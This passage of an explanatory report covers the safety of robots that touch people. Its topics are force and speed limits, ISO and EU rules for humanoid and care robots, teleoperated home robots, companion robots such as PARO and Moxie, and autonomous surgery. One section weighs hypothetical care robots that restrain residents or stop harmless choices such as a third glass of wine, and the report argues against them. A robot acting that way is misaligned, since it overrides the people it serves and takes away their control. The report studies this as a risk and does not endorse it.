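The other method allows contact but limits its force. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits draw on tests in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 parts of the body of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. For a trapped body part, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) and 65 newtons on the face (roughly 6.5 kilograms). If the contact lasts less than half a second and the person can move away, the chest limit doubles, but the face limit does not.

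Engineers convert these forces into speeds by treating flesh as a spring. The robot must arrive slowly enough that the spring never pushes back harder than the limit:

*v* = *F* / √(*k* × *μ*), where *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

Here *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, *m*₁ is the moving mass of the robot and *m*₂ is the mass of the body part that takes the blow. The standard's body model gives the chest a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 40 kilograms, and the face 75 newtons per millimetre and 4.4 kilograms. For an arm with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, the formula gives these speeds:

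| Body region | Force limit, trapped | Force limit, brief impact | Top speed if the person can recoil | Top speed if the person is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | No higher limit | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The last column follows a stricter version that Zanella and colleagues recommend, because someone pinned against a wall cannot move to absorb any of the blow. A robot that cannot tell a chest from a face, or a free person from a trapped one, has to use the lowest speed that might apply, which is far below walking pace.

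The limits fit a factory better than a care home. They are based on the onset of either pain or minor injury, such as swelling, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements* by DGUV, the German accident insurers who helped develop them. A frail woman of ninety may bruise or break a bone under a force that a healthy volunteer barely notices, and if she has advanced dementia, she may be unable to say that it hurts. The risk also depends on what the robot is holding, because a fork concentrates the same force on a much smaller area than a padded gripper does. For this reason, the 2025 edition no longer classes robots themselves as collaborative. Only a particular application can qualify, and its installer must measure the contact forces, which nobody does in a living room each time the furniture moves.

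ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the scope statement for the first part of the industrial robot standard, excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can reach. These robots fall mainly under ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, which covers mobile servants, devices that physically assist people and machines that carry them. It also addresses hazards that matter less when robots are fenced off in factories, including wrong decisions by the robot.

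ISO is now revising that standard. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed text covers risk assessment and different situations of use but sets no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for robots that work closely with people. Governments should handle enforcement, but the lack of test methods is more serious because two manufacturers could both claim to comply after checking different things.

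Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Owns the Robot?* that the 2014 standard also does not appear to address psychological safety. The 22 people they asked about robots that coach users on their wellbeing worried less about injury than about attachment and emotional harm.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

The emergency stop on an ordinary factory arm cuts the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its balance, so without power it falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an installation whose emergency stop leaves the power on so that the robot can come to a controlled standstill. The stop therefore relies on the robot's motors and balance software, which may themselves have failed.

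A falling robot releases far more energy than the contact limits allow. In the standard's model, a brief blow to the chest at the permitted limit stores about 1.6 joules in the flesh. If a 30-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, it releases about 200 joules. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but even a small part would be many times the limit.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes having the emergency stop start a separate controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe position. This can fail too, for example in mid-stride, so a second program learns to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. The researchers demonstrated it on a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid. The prediction is useful only if it comes early enough for the robot to slow down or put down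 its load. A position such as sitting or kneeling is also not safe everywhere. Cruise's driverless car dragged a woman while pulling over, and a humanoid could similarly lower itself onto a toddler.

No published ISO standard covers this problem. ISO 25785-1, the first written for robots that must actively balance, was a committee draft out for consultation in June 2026. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, work began in July 2025 and is scheduled to take three years, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. A second part, on installing the robots, is to follow.

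Even then, ISO 25785-1 will not cover homes, although companies are already selling humanoids to households. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits the standard to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for other settings. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, lists balance, emotional influence and untrained users among the risks that existing standards overlook. ISO 25785-1 addresses balance, but only in workplaces, where people are most likely to be trained.

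### What EU law will ask of autonomous machines

Unlike most standards, the EU's Machinery Regulation is mandatory. From 20 January 2027, it sets requirements for machines that act with varying degrees of autonomy or whose behaviour evolves through learning. These machines must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the records must remain available for a year. The machine must also communicate its planned actions to the people working with it in a way they can understand, and its designers must consider the psychological stress of working beside it.

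An outside body must assess any self-evolving system that performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path. It is debatable whether this rule covers software that learned from data in the laboratory but no longer changes after sale.

Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop or restart them or send them to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to danger, and it may not run while the function is off. The function is a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, because nobody has to approve the machine's actions. The regulation also requires that an emergency stop create no additional risks, which is hard for the designer of a humanoid to guarantee.

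The regulation may not apply to every home robot. It excludes household appliances that EU laws on electrical and radio equipment cover, and a manufacturer might argue that a laundry-folding robot is such an appliance. That would be a poor outcome, because households have no safety engineer to handle risks the law leaves out. The EU could cover these robots when it writes the AI Act's requirements into machinery law.

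### Operators who can see into the house

In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. The company advertised NEO as able to do chores by itself. For a chore it has not learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates the robot through its cameras. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, an employee controlled everything it did, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

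This goes further than the remote assistance that most driverless taxis use, because the operator moves the robot's hands. It may well prevent accidents, since a person is less likely than new software to mistake a pet for laundry. But the more closely the operator supervises the robot, the more they see of the household's private life. A home robot's cameras film people in their bedrooms, as well as their medicines and children, while a taxi's cameras mostly film public streets.

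At the launch, 1X said that its staff could not take control without the owner's approval, that owners could put rooms off limits, that software could blur people in the picture, and that lights on the robot would show when someone was operating it. These measures are sensible, but an operator who can steer around a blurred child may not see that her fingers are in the drawer the robot is about to close. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, told Stern that 1X needs data from homes to improve the product, so some of the filming serves the company rather than the household's safety.

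The owner's approval does not cover everyone the cameras record. A visiting friend or a paid carer may not know that a stranger is watching them. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) identified human control as a value in the research on social robots, along with the privacy of bystanders and of intimate spaces. Images from home robots can also leak. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media through contractors who labelled the data.

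Hidden operators are an old practice in robotics. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) notes that researchers usually controlled therapy robots remotely, without the patient's knowledge. Gale Lucas and colleagues found that people confide more readily in what they believe is a computer, so a hidden operator might hear things that the patient would not have told a person. The AI Act's disclosure rule requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, but not that a human is controlling it. A light on the robot can alert people to an operator only if everyone in the room knows what it means.

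A household can sometimes keep its privacy without giving up human control of the robot. The owner could approve unusual actions from a phone, or the robot could send an operator a simplified outline of the room. Buyers also need to know how much of the work operators do, because a household that expects an operator for an hour a month might refuse one for an hour a day.

### Robots for older people

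In care homes, the person a robot touches often did not choose it. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 248 publications found in early 2023 and identified at least 60 broad ethical issues. It catalogued the arguments without judging which are sound. The review covers social robots such as PARO, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked.

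Deception is a prominent objection. Some people with dementia take PARO for a living animal, and part of its benefit may depend on that belief. If a resident knows the seal is a machine and enjoys it anyway, nobody has deceived her. If she forgets within a minute of being told, staff must decide whether to keep correcting her, which may distress her for no lasting gain. Letting her believe the seal is alive seems kinder, but it also suits a care home that wants to buy a robot instead of employing another nurse. Leineweber and colleagues list this among the questions that remain unsettled in the literature.

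Opponents also fear that robots will replace human contact. Supporters reply that robots can do the chores and leave staff more time to talk. Leineweber and colleagues point out a contradiction, because a social robot takes over the talking. A simpler machine with no social features could do the chores that supporters have in mind, such as carrying things or disinfecting door handles. But some chores also provide company. A resident without visitors may have her longest conversation of the day during the ten minutes when someone helps her dress.

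A robot with arms could also stop people from hurting themselves. In a 2012 article that the review quotes, Sharkey and Sharkey imagined a robot that notices danger at home. It might first warn the person, then turn off a forgotten cooker, and finally gently hold back someone about to climb on a chair. They feared a slippery slope "towards authoritarian robotics". Austria's bioethics commission described a robot that prevents someone from pouring a third glass of wine, which shows how quickly protection can become control over harmless choices.

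Contact limits do not protect people from being restrained, because a robot can hold someone's arm for an hour without causing pain. The law on restraint usually assumes a human carer. In England and Wales, for example, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets a carer restrain someone who cannot make the decision themselves only if the carer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm, and the restraint must be proportionate. When a robot acts alone, nobody forms that belief about that person at that moment. Turning off the cooker is much easier to defend, because it removes the danger without touching the person, and someone can turn the cooker back on. If a robot ever holds people back, it should do so only for the seconds needed to prevent a fall or keep someone out of traffic, and it should call a carer at once.

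### Who consents, and who can refuse

PARO's design can leave someone without a way to refuse it. Its switch is hidden between its tail fins, and a 2019 review by Lillian Hung and colleagues found that older people with dementia did not know how to turn it on or off. Staff could switch it off, so they had control of the robot rather than the person holding it. The review also found that PARO sometimes made people angry, fearful or agitated, and these people most need a switch they can find or a robot that stops when they push it away.

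Families or legal guardians usually decide for people who cannot decide for themselves, but relatives have their own interests. Marcello Ienca and colleagues warned in 2016 that relatives might press someone who can still decide into accepting a robot because it saves them time. A person's ability to decide also varies. A man with early dementia may understand a robot well in the morning and be frightened of it by evening, so a signature from last month is weak evidence that he accepts it now. A better arrangement combines permission from him or his representative with a rule that staff remove the robot whenever he resists it. If he shares a room, the other residents also need a say.

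### What the trials found

The best-known large trial of PARO gives some support to both sides. Wendy Moyle and colleagues reported in 2017 on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group spent 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks, another received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and a third had usual care. In video recordings, people with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those with usual care. Compared with the switched-off seal, the working one only made people look and talk more. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

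Much of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold. This weakens the case for deception, because an ordinary toy seal isn't designed to seem alive. In 2013, Hayley Robinson and colleagues published more favourable results from a smaller trial in New Zealand. Among 40 residents, those who spent time with PARO became less lonely than those who took part in other activities.

Leineweber and colleagues conclude that many claims about quality of life still lack sufficient evidence. The same is true of many fears. For instance, whether residents lose human contact depends on what a care home does with the staff time it saves.

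Staff shortages are the strongest practical argument for robots. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than in 2022. Yong Suk Lee, Toshiaki Iizuka and Karen Eggleston found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots tended to employ more care workers, keep them longer and use physical restraints less. This may be because better-run homes are more likely to buy robots, but the finding does not fit the prediction that robots will replace care workers. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which detect, for example, when a resident is getting out of bed. These robots raise privacy questions, but care workers still do the work that involves touching and talking to residents.

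In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a nursing home where robots created work for staff, who had to move, clean and supervise them. The staff soon stopped using a lifting machine because it took too long. A care home that wants to relieve its staff should therefore count the staff hours a robot requires as well as those it saves.

### When the robot goes away

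A robot that succeeds in comforting someone creates a different danger, because it can be withdrawn. In December 2024, the American company Embodied told customers that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 companion robot for children, would probably stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Parents had to explain to young children why a robot they saw as a friend would no longer answer. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running.

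*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) offers a way to tell which of these ties are serious. In psychology, a child is attached to someone if she seeks that person out for comfort when frightened and explores more confidently when they are near. Fondness or frequent use is not enough. A social bond requires a preference for one particular partner, whose presence measurably steadies the person's emotions and body, for instance by reducing stress. Khan and Blagrove argue that researchers often claim such relationships with robots without testing for them.

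Their criteria support an argument for continuity rather than prohibition. If a person has come to rely on a robot for stability, taking it away removes that support, and an overnight ban does the same harm as a bankruptcy. A company that deliberately designs a robot to create such a tie should therefore have to keep the robot running or phase it out. This could mean a long notice period, a version that works without the company's servers, and help in moving the person's reliance to other people.

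Supporters of a ban can answer that preventing attachment is better than managing its end, especially for children, and that a duty of continuity gives the company a reason to keep people dependent. This is a good argument about robots not yet sold. China already forbids companion services from offering minors virtual relatives. But the argument is much weaker for someone who has talked to the same robot every evening for two years. A legislature could restrict new sales to children and still require companies to support the robots already in their homes.

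### Surgery without a surgeon's hands

Unlike other robots that touch people, surgical robots are supposed to cut them, but most do so only as a surgeon moves the controls. Audrey Lee and colleagues examined 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023 and found that 86 percent only assisted a surgeon who stayed in continuous control. Six percent could propose a way to carry out a task and then perform it with the surgeon's approval.

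In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that their system, SRT-H, had performed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human intervention. In 17 steps, it grasped the tissue, placed clips on the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body, and cut between the clips. It completed all eight attempts, though more slowly than an expert surgeon.

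SRT-H learned from recordings of people performing the same steps on other pig organs. One part of the software uses the camera images to choose the next step, including corrections when a movement has gone wrong, and states it in ordinary language. Another part turns that instruction into movement. A surgeon can therefore read the planned step and correct it in words. The robot still succeeded when the researchers changed its starting position and added dye that looked like blood.

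The robot did not separate the gallbladder from the liver, and the organs came from dead animals, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. Eight successes are also very little evidence of safety. A system that failed 31 percent of the time would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. By the 3/*n* rule, a robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that it is no worse.

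The team said it next wanted to train the system on more kinds of surgery and attempt a complete operation. Later in 2025, Krieger's group and others published SutureBot, a benchmark for robots that stitch by themselves, with 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, passing it through tissue and tying a knot. Stitching is harder to automate than clipping because soft tissue changes shape with every pull.

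Approval before action suits this operation unusually well, because the surgeon can take ten seconds to check that the right duct has been clipped before the robot cuts it. Only a few of the cuts are irreversible, so the surgeon would not face the hundreds of prompts that wear down people who supervise software agents. The patient can also agree to the arrangement beforehand, which many people with dementia cannot do with a care robot.

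The surgeon's skill is harder to preserve. If an artery tears, someone has to take over within seconds, and Bainbridge's irony of automation implies that a surgeon who mostly watches will be out of practice. A hospital that used such a robot for routine operations would have to have its surgeons perform some of those operations by hand, even if the robot did them slightly better.
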